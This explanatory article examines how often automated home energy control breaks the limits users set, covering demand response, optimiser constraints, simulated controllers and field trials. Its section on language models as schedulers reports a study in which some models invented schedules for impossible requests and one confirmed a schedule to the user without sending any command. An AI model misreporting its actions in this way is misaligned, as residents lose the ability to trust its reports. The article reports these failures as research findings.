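# How often automated home energy control breaks the limits users set

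## Home energy control and what counts as a broken limit

In home energy control, an outside company changes when, or how hard, a household's appliances run. The appliance is usually an air conditioner or heat pump, which the company controls through an internet-connected thermostat, or an electric car on its charger. In return for a payment or a cheaper tariff, the household lets software schedule the device within limits that the residents have set or accepted, such as a temperature range, a ready-by time (the hour by which the car must reach its target charge) or the right to refuse. The software is an optimiser, which means it computes the schedule that costs least or earns most within the limits its operator gives it.

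Demand response is the older and broader name for the practice. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a yearly staff report of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, defines it as a change in customers' normal electricity use in response to prices, or to payments meant to lower use when power is expensive or the grid is under strain. A demand response event is one such period, commonly two to four hours on a hot afternoon. The operator may be the utility that sells the power or an aggregator, a firm that controls many homes' devices together and sells the combined flexibility. For cars, the practice is called managed charging, and it can happen on any night the car is plugged in.

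### Who wants the load moved, and who gets paid

A central air conditioner draws about 3 kilowatts. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty calculate in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (2026) that cutting this by a third in 10,000 homes reduces the load on the grid by 10 megawatts. Real programmes are larger. Arizona Public Service has 90,000 enrolled thermostats that can take 140 megawatts off the peak, enough to serve 22,000 Arizona homes (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025). This gives a utility a cheap substitute for a power station that would run only a few hours a year.

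Demand response can also help prevent blackouts when the grid is strained. During the June 2025 heat wave, PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic, used demand response from homes and businesses to cut its peaks by more than 4,000 megawatts, against a peak demand of about 162,000 megawatts, according to FERC. That August, after PJM lost a substation near Baltimore, demand response and a voltage reduction together limited a potential 1,200-megawatt blackout to 20 megawatts for 28 minutes.

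Demand response revenue in PJM rose 240% from 2024 to 2025, to $523.6 million, and 88% of it came from emergency demand response, as Howland (2026) reported in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*. Most of that money probably goes to businesses. A virtual power plant is a fleet of small devices that one operator runs as if it were a single generator, and the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the residential share of virtual power plants' wholesale-market capacity at 10.2% in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *North American virtual power plants added 4.5GW of new capacity in 2024*.

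Households receive modest payments for taking part. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District pays up to $50 for joining its thermostat programme and then $25 a year, for as many as fifteen summer events of up to four hours each. If the utility calls all fifteen, the yearly payment comes to $1.67 an event. Southern California Edison offers owners of Google's Nest thermostats up to $75 a year, writes Alexandra Costo for the University of Chicago. The thermostat's maker also earns money. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual subscription and a charge per device, which outside firms pay for the right to send commands.

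SMUD's accounts show where these payments start to conflict with the household's comfort. California's capacity rules credit a programme with the load it removes in the weakest of four hours. In the first hour, most of the air conditioners stop. Later, the houses warm up to the new setpoint (the temperature the thermostat is told to hold) and the air conditioners restart, while some people get too hot and override the change. An override in the weakest hour lowers the value of the entire fleet. SMUD staggered the start times, so that new homes join as the reductions from earlier ones fade, and left people's ability to override unchanged. Operators can also keep the reduction steady by making overrides harder, and some have.

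### One command, from the utility to the wall

Suppose an operator wants less load between 4 and 7 p.m. the next day. Bourg and colleagues, of the Californian aggregator Olivine and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describe the whole process of responding to such a request, based on their trials of 75 thermostats in 63 homes.

Software run by Olivine, the aggregator, downloaded the next day's hourly prices and worked out which hours to avoid. It then sent a schedule over a paid, proprietary connection to the thermostat maker's servers, which were its only link to the thermostats. The servers translated the schedule into instructions for each device and sent them over the homes' Wi-Fi.

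How much Olivine, the aggregator, could change depended on the brand of thermostat. With the first brand, Olivine chose which homes to adjust and when, but the household's preference settings, stored in the manufacturer's system, determined the number of degrees, between 1 and 4°F. With the second brand, Olivine could choose the number of degrees itself. The second manufacturer also offered a setting that blocks users from overriding changes, but Olivine left it off, so every participant could cancel at any time.

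Documentation from the manufacturer ecobee shows how its thermostats handle competing settings. A demand response event overrides the household's weekly schedule for a few hours without changing it. Several such overrides can be active at once, so ecobee's *Event Object* ranks them. A hold, meaning a fixed temperature that replaces the schedule for a time, ranks first. Demand response ranks below it, and a vacation setting lower still. A hold set by the household therefore takes priority over a demand response event.

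Each ecobee demand-response event is marked to show whether the user can cancel it. According to a May 2016 entry in ecobee's *Change Log*, if an app sends a hold during an event and the requested temperature is outside the event's permitted range, the system "silently" moves it to the edge of the range. Someone who asks for 70°F during an event with a floor of 76°F would get 76°F and no error message. ecobee advises app developers to look up the range first. Only utility and energy-management accounts can issue events, according to ecobee's *DemandResponse Object*. By default, users are notified on the thermostat, on the web portal and by email, but the issuer can turn off each of these notices.

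The manufacturer holds the household's temperature settings, the occupant can change them at the wall or in an app, and the utility gets temporary permission to override them. For a car, the driver sets a target charge and a ready-by time in an app, and the operator's software chooses when to charge within those limits. The software may connect through the charger or through the car itself. Smartcar, a firm that links vehicles to energy companies, connects through the car. Everyday Electric (2026), which calls itself the operator of the largest residential virtual power plant in the United States, bought Smartcar in October 2026. A car can also have its own charging timer, which may conflict with the settings in the app.

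Many commands have no effect. In Olivine's trials, some thermostats were offline, and others rejected cooling commands because they were switched off or in heating mode. The first brand also had a permanent hold, which let a household block automation entirely, knowingly or not.

### From switches to setpoints

American utilities began controlling home appliances in the 1930s with timers that kept them off at set hours, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 chapter *Conventional Technologies for Electric Utilities in the 1990s*. Radio switches followed. *Motorola's Ted Miller sees load management as a major growth area* recounts that Motorola built some for Detroit Edison's water heaters, and that in 1975 the Ohio supplier Buckeye Power installed a computer that delayed water heating whenever load reached a preset level. By 1983 utilities controlled 643,910 residential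 water heaters and 491,695 residential air conditioners.

In the air-conditioner version, a one-way signal made a switch cut off the compressor for some minutes in each hour. The utility did not learn how warm the house had become, and the customer could not override the switch. In the 1970s, Arkansas Power and Light tested how long compressors could stay off. *Radio control of a/c compressors cools energy demand at peak* reports that customers noticed the heat once the machine was off for more than 15 minutes in the hour. Of 206 customers who answered a questionnaire, about 78% had felt no change in temperature. Among those who reported a faulty air conditioner, 62.3% did not know whether the remote control was to blame, which would have been hard to tell because the switch gave no sign of when it was working.

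The Office of Technology Assessment recognized in 1985 that more direct control by utilities raised the risk of unhappy customers, while less control made cuts in load less dependable. It was already describing thermostats designed for load management. According to Liddell and colleagues, the modern form arrived in the mid-2000s, when utilities began raising the setpoint by a few degrees instead of stopping the air conditioner. This was cheaper for utilities because they no longer had to buy and install a switch in every home. It was also gentler, and customers could override it.

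The change from switches to thermostats also made it possible to measure how often control breaks a limit. A switch enforced a runtime in minutes, which households don't think about. A thermostat holds a temperature that someone chose, and the manufacturer's servers record when someone changes it back. Nearly all the evidence on overrides comes from those records, which don't capture discomfort that didn't lead anyone to touch the thermostat.

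### Five things people call a broken limit

Strictly, a breach is an outcome that falls outside a limit the user stated and that the user had not agreed to. Complaints and news reports use "broke the limit" more broadly.

The mildest case is an agreed adjustment that the user dislikes. A family keeps its house at 74°F and joins a programme whose terms let the utility add 4°F for up to four hours. One afternoon the thermostat is at 78°F, the baby can't sleep, and someone turns it back down. The override is good evidence that the family was uncomfortable, but not that the utility broke a limit, because the family had agreed to the adjustment. Such adjustments can be large. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response*, a conference paper from Northeastern University, gives a range of 2 to 6°F for hours at a time, regardless of comfort. California's technical specification, which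 Energy Code Ace reproduces in *Appendix JA5 Technical Specifications For Occupant Controlled Smart Thermostats*, makes 4°F the default and requires that occupants be able to change it.

The clearest broken limit is a missed one, as when a driver asks for 80% by 7 a.m. and finds the car at 55%, or a household sets a ceiling of 78°F and the room reaches 81°F. The control may not be the cause, though. The optimiser may have started charging too late, the charger may have lost its connection, or the driver may have plugged in at 5 a.m., too late for any schedule to deliver the charge. Arkansas Power and Light usually traced its complaints to thin insulation, dirty filters or undersized air conditioners. A fair count of missed limits therefore needs a comparison with what would have happened without the control.

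A device can also break a limit by blocking a manual override. For example, someone at home with a fever turns the thermostat down to 72°F, and it goes back to 78°F. A period when the device blocks overrides is called a lockout, which customers in Colorado experienced in 2022. Terms sometimes permit lockouts in emergencies, and a utility can then argue that the customer agreed. That argument is weak when the customer joined on the understanding that they could always leave an event, because the right to refuse was one of their limits.

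Some people do not know that they accepted any control. A couple might buy a discounted thermostat from their utility's online shop and find the next summer that their house warms up at five o'clock for no apparent reason. *One Million DR Enrollments in North America*, from the software firm Uplight, lists thermostats that utilities sell already enrolled among the ways the firm reached one million enrollments. *Grid Resiliency*, from the thermostat manufacturer ecobee, describes the company's own programme, which needs no manual sign-up, though customers can opt out in the app. Buyers may well have read a clear notice. But those who never saw one have had no occasion to set a limit, so the software cannot break one and the records show perfect compliance.

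The hardest case to classify is a limit that the operator persuaded the user to loosen. For example, an app might offer a driver a small credit for moving the ready-by time from 7 to 9, and repeat the offer until the driver accepts. A car ready at 9 would then count as on time. Milder pressure is already common. In Olivine's trials, both makers' screens presented control events as chances to save money, and one showed a piggy bank. SMUD has a price option that adds 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, partly to discourage customers from overriding, in exchange for slightly cheaper power at most other summer hours. People who knowingly accept such a deal have made a trade and have not been wronged. But these cases complicate the count, because an operator can lower its breach rate by persuading users to loosen their limits.

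### How often, out of what

Even for a single type of breach, "how often" is meaningless without a denominator. In a hypothetical case, 100 homes with one thermostat each go through ten four-hour events. Ten homes override five times each, and the other ninety never do. The 50 overrides are spread evenly across the events, and each happens with one hour of the event left.

| Counting by | Calculation | Rate |
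|---|---|---|
| Device-hours that users cancelled | 50 of 4,000 | 1.25% |
| Device-events (one device in one event) | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Homes that ever overrode | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Device-events in those ten homes only | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Events with at least one override | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Every line is correct. An operator estimating how much load it can rely on needs the count of device-hours or device-events. A regulator assessing how many people the programme treats badly needs the count of homes, and should also ask about the ten.

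For electric cars, the natural unit is the charging session. A driver who plugs in 300 nights a year, with a 1% chance each night that the car misses its ready-by time, can expect three misses a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one miss in the year is about 95%. A service that meets the driver's target in 99% of sessions could therefore still fail nearly every driver at least once a year.

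The denominator also changes as customers leave a programme. Bourg and colleagues note that utilities remove participants who keep opting out or who deliver little. A programme's later figures therefore describe the more patient customers. Other participants leave on their own. Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled* reports that about 20% of US homes with a smart thermostat are in a demand response programme and a further 13% used to be. Any survey of current members therefore misses nearly two in five of the households that ever joined, though some of them will have left for ordinary reasons, such as moving house.

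Commands that never took effect cause a similar problem. If a program sends 100 commands, 20 fail because the thermostat is offline, and 20 are rejected, only 60 events begin. If people then override 12 of those events, that is 12% of the commands sent but 20% of the events that began. The count of overrides can also be unreliable, because "opt-outs" in Olivine's data included cases where another smart-home system, not a person, had changed the setting.

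Even the number of events can mislead. Parks Associates, which wrote its study with the demand response company Resideo Grid Services, cites Resideo data in which the number of events rose 173% between 2021 and 2024, while the average device took part in only 2% more. Operators had begun to call smaller groups of homes more often. The rate of broken limits per event and the rate per home could therefore have moved in opposite directions over those years, even if nobody was treated differently.

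### How many homes are enrolled

The newest official US total, which FERC published in December 2025, is 10.6 million customers enrolled in incentive programmes in 2023, up 2.4% in a year. It covers all classes of customer and all kinds of incentive programme, including contracts under which a factory agrees to power interruptions. The large majority are homes. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that 93% of the 9.3 million customers enrolled in 2014 were residential, each receiving about $40 a year. The same share of the 2023 total would be just under 10 million homes. The count is noisy, since a single utility's report lowered it by about 720,000 between 2022 and 2023.

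Far fewer of those homes have a thermostat that someone else can adjust. Parks Associates estimates about four million, using data up to around 2024. Company counts are higher. Costo gives about five million households for the aggregator Renew Home alone. Renew Home renamed itself Everyday Electric in October 2026 (Martucci 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*) and now claims 6 gigawatts of flexible capacity across "millions of homes".

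One company cannot have more homes than the whole country, so the two figures must measure different things. Differences in dates and definitions may explain the gap. Or the company may count every home its software can reach, while a household survey counts only people who know they are enrolled.

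## How an optimiser treats a user's limit

Whether an optimiser keeps to a household's limit depends largely on how a programmer wrote that limit into it. A hard constraint is a limit that no schedule may break, whatever the cost. A soft constraint lets a schedule break the limit but adds a set penalty to the schedule's cost. Both give the same schedule on most nights, but different ones when power is expensive or time is short.

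### A car that needs 28 kWh by 07:00

Suppose a driver plugs in during the evening and needs 28 kWh by 07:00. The charger delivers 7 kW, so the job takes four hours. Three of the hours before 07:00 cost 10p per kWh and the rest cost 40p. Call the price in hour t pₜ, and the energy the car takes in that hour xₜ. If charging wastes nothing, the optimiser's task is to

> minimise Σ pₜxₜ
>
> subject to 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 7 in every hour before 07:00, and Σ xₜ ≥ 28

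The optimiser minimises the electricity bill. The limit of 7 kW is the charger's power, and the requirement of at least 28 kWh is the driver's target. Only charging before 07:00 counts towards the target, which builds in the ready-by time. The optimiser charges at full power in the three cheap hours (21 kWh for £2.10) and buys the last 7 kWh at 40p per kWh (£2.80), for a total of £4.90. Because the target is a hard constraint, it would buy the last 7 kWh even at £4 per kWh.

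To soften the target, the programmer adds a variable s for the missing energy and a penalty of λ for each missing kWh:

> minimise Σ pₜxₜ + λs
>
> subject to 0 ≤ xₜ ≤ 7, s ≥ 28 − Σ xₜ, and s ≥ 0

| Penalty per missing kWh | Cost of charging fully | Cost of stopping at 21 kWh | What the optimiser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p | £4.90 | £2.10 energy + £2.10 penalty = £4.20 | Leaves the car 7 kWh short |
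| 50p | £4.90 | £2.10 energy + £3.50 penalty = £5.60 | Charges fully |

The penalty is a number inside the software, and the driver doesn't receive it as money. With the 30p setting, the driver gets a bill of £2.10 and a car with three-quarters of the energy requested.

The optimiser's choice switches when the penalty reaches 40p per kWh, the price of the most expensive hour the car needs. Above that threshold the soft limit gives the same result as the hard one, and control engineers call such a penalty exact. But the threshold moves with the price. On a night when the fourth hour costs 60p, the 50p penalty is too low, because charging fully costs £6.30 and stopping early still counts as £5.60. A payment to the operator can have the same effect. If the grid pays 15p for each kWh the car does not take in a 40p hour, the optimiser counts stopping early as £4.55, against £4.90 for a full charge,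 and leaves the car 7 kWh short. So a soft limit that holds on most nights can fail on the few when the grid is under strain, which is also when the operator has most to gain.

How far an optimiser misses a limit also depends on the shape of the penalty. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, square the amount by which a temperature misses its range, so small misses add very little to the penalty. If the car's penalty were 5p times the square of the missing kWh, the car would end up 4 kWh short. Raising the 5p to 50p would cut the shortfall to 0.4 kWh, but no finite value would eliminate it.

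### When no schedule can comply

If the driver instead plugs in at 05:00, two hours at 7 kW deliver only 14 kWh, so no optimiser can reach 28 kWh. With a hard target, the problem is infeasible (no schedule satisfies all the constraints), and the solver returns an error instead of a plan. The charger then does whatever the programmer separately chose for this case, which might be to charge at full power, repeat yesterday's plan or stay off.

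The soft version always produces a plan, though it may be a bad one. If electricity costs 40p per kWh in both remaining hours, a 50p penalty makes the optimiser charge at full power and deliver 14 kWh. With a 30p penalty, the driver who plugged in late and is in the greatest hurry gets no charge, because missing all 28 kWh counts as £8.40, while charging for two hours and falling 14 kWh short counts as £9.80.

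The software with the 50p penalty delivered 14 kWh by 07:00, the same as an ordinary charger would have, so it did the driver no harm, although a log of missed ready-by times would list the session as a failure. The software with the 30p penalty delivered 14 kWh less than an ordinary charger would have.

### Temperature limits and why engineers soften them

A household can set a temperature limit on a command or on a result. If a programme's terms let the operator raise the air conditioner's setpoint by up to 2°C, the limit is on a command, and the operator's software can always keep to it. A comfort range, such as 20 to 24°C in the living room, is a limit on a result, because the room's temperature also depends on the weather, the insulation and whether someone has left a window open.

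*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a house model simple enough to work out by hand. The next hour's indoor temperature is 95% of the present one, plus 5% of the outdoor temperature, plus up to 3°C from a 3 kW heat pump running at full power. If the house starts at 16°C, which the household allows while everyone is out, and it is 6°C outside, one hour at full power warms it to 18.5°C and two hours to 20.9°C. If the family wants at least 20°C from 17:00, the heat pump has to start by 15:00. If it starts then and they come home at 16:00, the house is 1.5°C too cold, and the controller can't prevent this because the heat pump is already at full power.

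If a house is too cold to reach 20°C by 16:00, an optimiser with a hard 20°C limit from that time would have no feasible solution and would return no heating schedule. To avoid this, engineers usually add a slack variable, which lets the temperature fall outside the user's range at a penalty. They measure these departures in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is 1°C outside the range for one hour, or 0.5°C for two hours.

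*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares hard temperature limits with soft ones, which the controller can break for a penalty. The study simulated a 192 m² family home in Brussels with a heat pump, using a public test system called BOPTEST, for three two-week periods outside summer. The main controller used model predictive control, which plans the next day from a model of the house and a forecast, carries out the first 15 minutes, and then plans again. With a very low penalty, the controller saved energy by never heating, which left the house about 7°C outside its range on average. With the highest of the twelve ordinary penalties, it broke the range by 6.5 kelvin-hours in two weeks. The hard limit reduced that to 4.3 kelvin-hours but used 7% more energy.

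Even the hard version broke the limit. The researchers had to implement it as a very large penalty because some test periods began with the house already outside its range and the heat pump could not cool, which made a strict rule infeasible. The simulator's ordinary controller, which had no information about when the family would be home, broke the range by 59 kelvin-hours, about half of them in the two hours after the comfort range changed.

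At the lower penalties, avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort took between 0.1 and 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from the highest ordinary penalty to the hard limit took about 13 kWh for each kelvin-hour avoided.

Shi and Jones found the same pattern in the same simulated house. The user sets a budget in advance, in kelvin-hours, for how far and how long the temperature can go outside the chosen range. The software tracks how much is left, widening the range while some remains and narrowing it when the budget runs out. With a budget equal to an average of 0.02°C outside the range, the house used 31.9% less energy than under the ordinary controller and broke its limits less. With ten times that budget, the saving rose only to 35.7%, so nearly all of it came from timing the heating better rather than from letting the house get cold. The drawback for the user is that the software treats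 the budget as an allowance to use up.

### A driver's deadline against a transformer's capacity

Some limits could be met if other people did not have limits too. Homes on a street share a transformer, which wears out faster when overloaded. In the most crowded scenario in *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (Reddy, 2026), 35 cars arrive between 2 and 7 p.m. and stay for two to five hours. Together they could draw 245 kW, but the transformer is rated for 100 kW and may carry 120 kW for short periods, and the houses already use much of that capacity.

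Reddy's optimiser minimises the sum of two terms, one for wear and one for unhappy drivers:

> Σ (Pₜ ÷ 100)^α + Σ πⱼ (δⱼ ÷ Eⱼ)

Here Pₜ is the load in kilowatts at time t, and α is a number above 1 that makes heavy loads count disproportionately. For car j, Eⱼ is the energy requested, δⱼ is the energy still missing at departure, and πⱼ is the weight given to that shortfall. The 120 kW ceiling remains a hard constraint, but the drivers' deadlines become soft ones, so a car may leave with less energy than its driver requested.

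The coefficient πⱼ determines which users' cars get less charge. Reddy says that it stands for flexibility, not for money or a user's importance. Commuters with fixed morning departures get high values. Reddy gives overnight home charging as an example of a low value, reasoning that a partly charged car is acceptable there. A driver who has entered a ready-by time of 07:00 might disagree, and the method has no step for checking this. Reddy's real-time version also stops charging when the added wear outweighs the benefit to the next car in line, so it can leave a car short of charge while the transformer still has spare capacity.

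How much charge drivers lose depends on the rule for sharing power. In the simulations of *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026), user satisfaction measures how fully cars were charged when they left. Charging every car as fast as possible gave almost 100% satisfaction but often overloaded the transformers. Waiting until just before each departure nearly ended the overloads but cut satisfaction to between 84 and 89%, because that rule relies on knowing exactly when drivers will leave. A rule that shared power more fairly averaged 79 to 84%. These averages are not breach rates, because an average of 85% could mean that every car was a little short or that one in seven was nearly empty.

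Learning software can come close to meeting one limit by neglecting the other. In the city-scale simulation of *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (2026), one learned controller almost avoided overloads by barely charging the cars. Two others missed the required level of driver satisfaction and also overloaded the transformers. The study's proposed controller left a quarter as much energy undelivered as simply giving cars turns, and it rarely caused overloads, so the two limits can sometimes be reconciled.

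### A simulated year in one house

Yuan and colleagues simulated a Wellington home through 2024 with real weather and electricity prices. The home had solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and an electric car that could feed power back into the house. The residents wanted 20 to 24°C from 17:00 to 09:00 and accepted 16 to 28°C at other times. The car had to leave each day with at least 80% charge, and its departure times and distances followed New Zealand's travel survey. Every controller used the same imperfect forecast, with temperatures off by about 1.3°C.

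Yuan and colleagues compared five controllers. One followed fixed rules, one used model predictive control, and three used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score, usually inside a simulator. The team's own reinforcement learning controller had a safety layer that corrected its commands.

| Controller | Yearly cost (NZ$) | Hours outside the comfort range | Average miss in those hours | Days the car left below 80% |
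|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the full safety layer | 3,266 | 103 | 0.5°C | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 3,575 | 329 | 0.4°C | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 2,683 | 1,443 | 0.15°C | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning with simpler corrections | 3,062 | 726 | 0.7°C | 0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 3,260 | 3,325 | 0.7°C | 73 |

Predictive control broke the comfort limit for 14 times as many hours as the controller with the full safety layer. Measured in kelvin-hours, the ratio falls to about four because predictive control's misses were long but small, and few people would notice 0.15°C. The plain reinforcement learner did far worse, leaving the house outside its comfort range for 38% of the year and the car short of its charging target on one day in five. Its results also varied widely between training runs. In one of the five runs the car missed its target every day, while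 in the other four the house broke the comfort limit instead.

Forecast error explains nearly all the time predictive control spent outside the range. With a perfect forecast it spent only 103 hours outside, the same as the controller with the full safety layer, so about 100 hours a year were probably unavoidable in that house. A cost-minimising plan tends to run right at the edge of the user's limits, which leaves no room for a forecast that is half a degree wrong. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, their controller warmed the house before dawn, then left the heat pump off for 17 hours while the temperature fell from 23.9 to exactly 20.0°C. The usual remedy is to plan for a narrower range than the household asked for. Shi and Jones base this margin on the size of past forecast errors.

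The extra 1,340 hours outside the range saved little or no money, since predictive control's yearly cost changed by at most NZ$10 between the perfect forecast and the poor one. These breaches were mistakes, whereas the optimiser left the 30p car above short because that was cheaper. A log of broken limits would record both in the same way, but a better forecast would fix only the mistakes.

The car's four missed days also came from a wrong assumption, this time about the driver. Predictive control assumed an average day with a departure at 08:00 and a 9 km trip. When the researchers gave the driver earlier departures, later returns and longer trips, the number of missed days rose from 5 to 14 under a perfect forecast. The typical trip in the model used only about 1% of the battery, so the car was probably short of charge mainly because the software had drained the battery to supply the house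 and had not yet recharged it.

### The last check before a command goes out

A safety layer checks each command before it reaches the device, and blocks or corrects any that would break a limit. In the example above, a car with h hours left before 07:00 can be at most 7h kWh short of its target, so at midnight any gap up to 49 kWh is safe. A car that needs 28 kWh must start charging by 03:00, and if the optimiser's command is to wait longer, the safety layer overrules it. Yuan and colleagues apply this rule at every step, and use a similar rule for the heat pump, based on the predicted temperature for the next hour.

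To see how much the safety layer contributed, they trained the same controller without it, this time under a perfect forecast. Hours outside the comfort range rose from 104 to 877, and the car missed its target on 122 days instead of none. The yearly cost fell by NZ$248, or about 8%, which is a rough estimate of what breaking the limits saved in this house. Adding the layer only after training also kept the car from missing its target, but left the house outside its comfort range for nearly twice as many hours as training with the layer in place.

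Another test shows the risk of limits that software has to meet only on average. A statistical rule replaced the part of the safety layer that protects the car: in at least nine weeks out of ten, the car's shortfall at departure should average no more than 5 percentage points a day. One version met that rule and still left the car below its 80% target on 205 days of the year. An operator could report such a system as compliant even though it missed the driver's target on most days.

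Most reinforcement learning for buildings has no layer that enforces limits on commands. According to the review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), it usually relies on penalties in the learning score, which cannot guarantee that any particular command will respect a limit. A layer that shifts each forbidden command to the nearest allowed one helps, but the review notes that it still needs a fallback. Researchers are also trying layers that need no model of the house. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes one that adjusts itself in real time and was tested in simulation with data from a real building.

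A safety layer can only enforce limits using the information it has. If a driver enters a departure time of 07:00 but leaves at 06:00, the car will be short of charge even though the layer calculated correctly. Blocking a command also leaves the device idle until it receives an acceptable one, and a car that has not yet charged will miss its target if it stays idle. The sensible default in that case is to charge at full power.

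### Language models as schedulers

Some researchers now let a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, set the schedule itself from a plain-language request such as "have the car ready before work". *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes an early example but leaves for future work the cases where the cheapest schedule conflicts with a limit.

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested those cases in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*. They gave five models the same tools for looking up British half-hourly prices and starting a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. When no limits conflicted, every model scheduled the requested appliances in at least 97% of runs. The researchers then wrote 13 scenarios in which the cheap schedule was forbidden, and ran each with a basic prompt and with one that put limits before cost. In one type of scenario,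 the home could draw no more than 9 kW. In another, no schedule could meet the request, and the correct response was to say so. In a third, the user asked for overnight charging while the calendar showed a departure at 05:30.

| Model | All conflict tests | 9 kW cap kept | Impossible request reported | Departure put before instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 92% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
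| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 86% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 83% | 33% / 100% |
| Qwen-3 32B (Alibaba) | 72% | 100% / 100% | 17% / 67% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 65% | 0% / 0% | 50% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (Meta) | 50% | 50% / 67% | 50% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the basic prompt and the second for the prompt that put limits first. The extra sentence in the second prompt often helped, but it made Llama worse on two of these three tests. The percentages are coarse because each scenario and prompt had three runs, and they are already out of date because newer models have overtaken all five. The kinds of failure are more useful. Qwen and Llama invented schedules for impossible requests in 7 and 6 runs respectively. In a scenario with no time to spare, Claude and Gemini correctly explained that the car had to be ready by 06:30, then started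 charging it half an hour too late. When Claude had to write its commands as ordinary text, it sometimes confirmed a schedule to the user without sending any command. In these last two cases, a resident reading the chat would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The test that sets the overnight instruction against the early departure is debatable. The researchers marked a model wrong if it followed the user's explicit words over the calendar. But the user had in effect set two limits that could not both hold, so the best response was probably to ask which mattered more.

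Jonah and colleagues conclude that ordinary software must check every schedule before a device runs it. Zhao, Deng and colleagues built such a checker in *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models proposed schedules, and a fixed program recalculated the power use and indoor temperature and rejected any schedule that broke a limit. For a single appliance, 45 of 54 runs produced a valid schedule. For a whole home with three appliances and a heat pump, none of the first 54 did. The researchers then had the checker list every step that needed changing instead of only the first error, and the two largest models produced valid schedules in six runs out of six. These schedules cost 19% and 88% more than the best possible one, which a conventional solver found in about 0.05 seconds, compared with 30 to 90 seconds for the models.

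The checker's guarantee holds only if the house behaves as modelled. When Zhao and colleagues changed the assumed starting temperature by 2°C or the effect of the heat pump by 10%, fewer of the approved schedules remained valid. They list forecast error, lost connections and residents who override the system among the things the model omits.

### From the simulator to a real house

Few researchers have tested these controllers in occupied homes. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found four earlier tests of reinforcement learning in residential buildings, totalling 43 days. They then ran predictive control and reinforcement learning for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant setpoint, predictive control saved 18.1% of energy and reinforcement learning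 saved 20.9%, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which saved more. Predictive control kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. Reinforcement learning kept the house cooler and led to three reports of discomfort, one soon after it started and two around the middle of the month.

Shi and Jones tested their budget method for three six-day periods in 2026 in an occupied Swiss house, with a comfort range they had adjusted to the residents' feedback. The budgets allowed the temperature to fall an average of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20°C below the range. The actual averages were 0.06, 0.11 and 0.11°C, the last in mild weather. One drop in temperature during the test came from a resident opening a window. The heat pump's own control, which the residents normally used, averaged 0.01°C below the range during a separate six days in February. In the simulator, the standard controller had broken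 the limits more than the optimiser with the tightest budget, but in the real house the heat pump's own control broke them least. Whether an optimiser improves on the old controls therefore depends on how generously they heated the house, and a simulator's standard controller is a poor guide to that.

Simulators also leave out much of what goes wrong in a commercial programme. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the fuller simulators, which includes cars with departure times and residents who override their thermostats. But it doesn't model the grid, so there is no limit on the power a building can draw except in a power cut, and a transformer's capacity can never conflict with a driver's need to charge. The simulated homes above also had no thermostats that dropped offline or rejected commands, as some did in Olivine's trials, and no drivers who entered the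 wrong ready-by time in an app.

The effect of operators' incentives is harder to establish. The home controllers in these studies minimise energy use or the household's own costs, whereas commercial operators also earn money from the grid. Shi and Jones list demand response as still to be tested. The studies show what happens to a limit at each penalty for breaking it, but not which penalty any company has chosen, or whether its software has a hard limit at all.

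## Randomised experiments with smart thermostats

In a simulator, researchers set the household's limits themselves and can count every hour outside them. In a real home, they have the thermostat's record of setpoints, indoor temperatures and manual changes, and must infer from it whether the occupants minded. A randomised experiment helps because researchers can compare automated homes with similar homes without the automation over the same weeks. Economists ran one in California in 2012 and 2013, one in Ontario in 2019, and one with a large Canadian utility in 2022 and 2023.

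In none of these experiments did the researchers count strict breaches of users' limits. The Canadian households had agreed to let software adjust their devices, and the Californian thermostats followed schedules the households had written. The researchers measured how far the automation moved people from what they preferred, or how often people cancelled it.

### Inviting homes by lottery

Comparing households that use automation with households that don't is misleading, because households choose whether to use it. Someone who works in an office all day is barely affected by a warm house, so they may be quicker to accept the automation and slower to override it. A company can't force people to use a feature, but it can choose at random whom to invite. Economists call this a randomised encouragement design.

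ecobee did this on a large scale in summer 2019, when it launched a set of energy-saving thermostat features called eco+. Demand Side Analytics' *Eco+ Thermostat Optimization Pilot* (2020), an evaluation that ecobee commissioned, describes a lottery among about 240,000 North American thermostats. ecobee invited the owners of 118,207 of them to enrol and left the other 118,163 alone as a control group.

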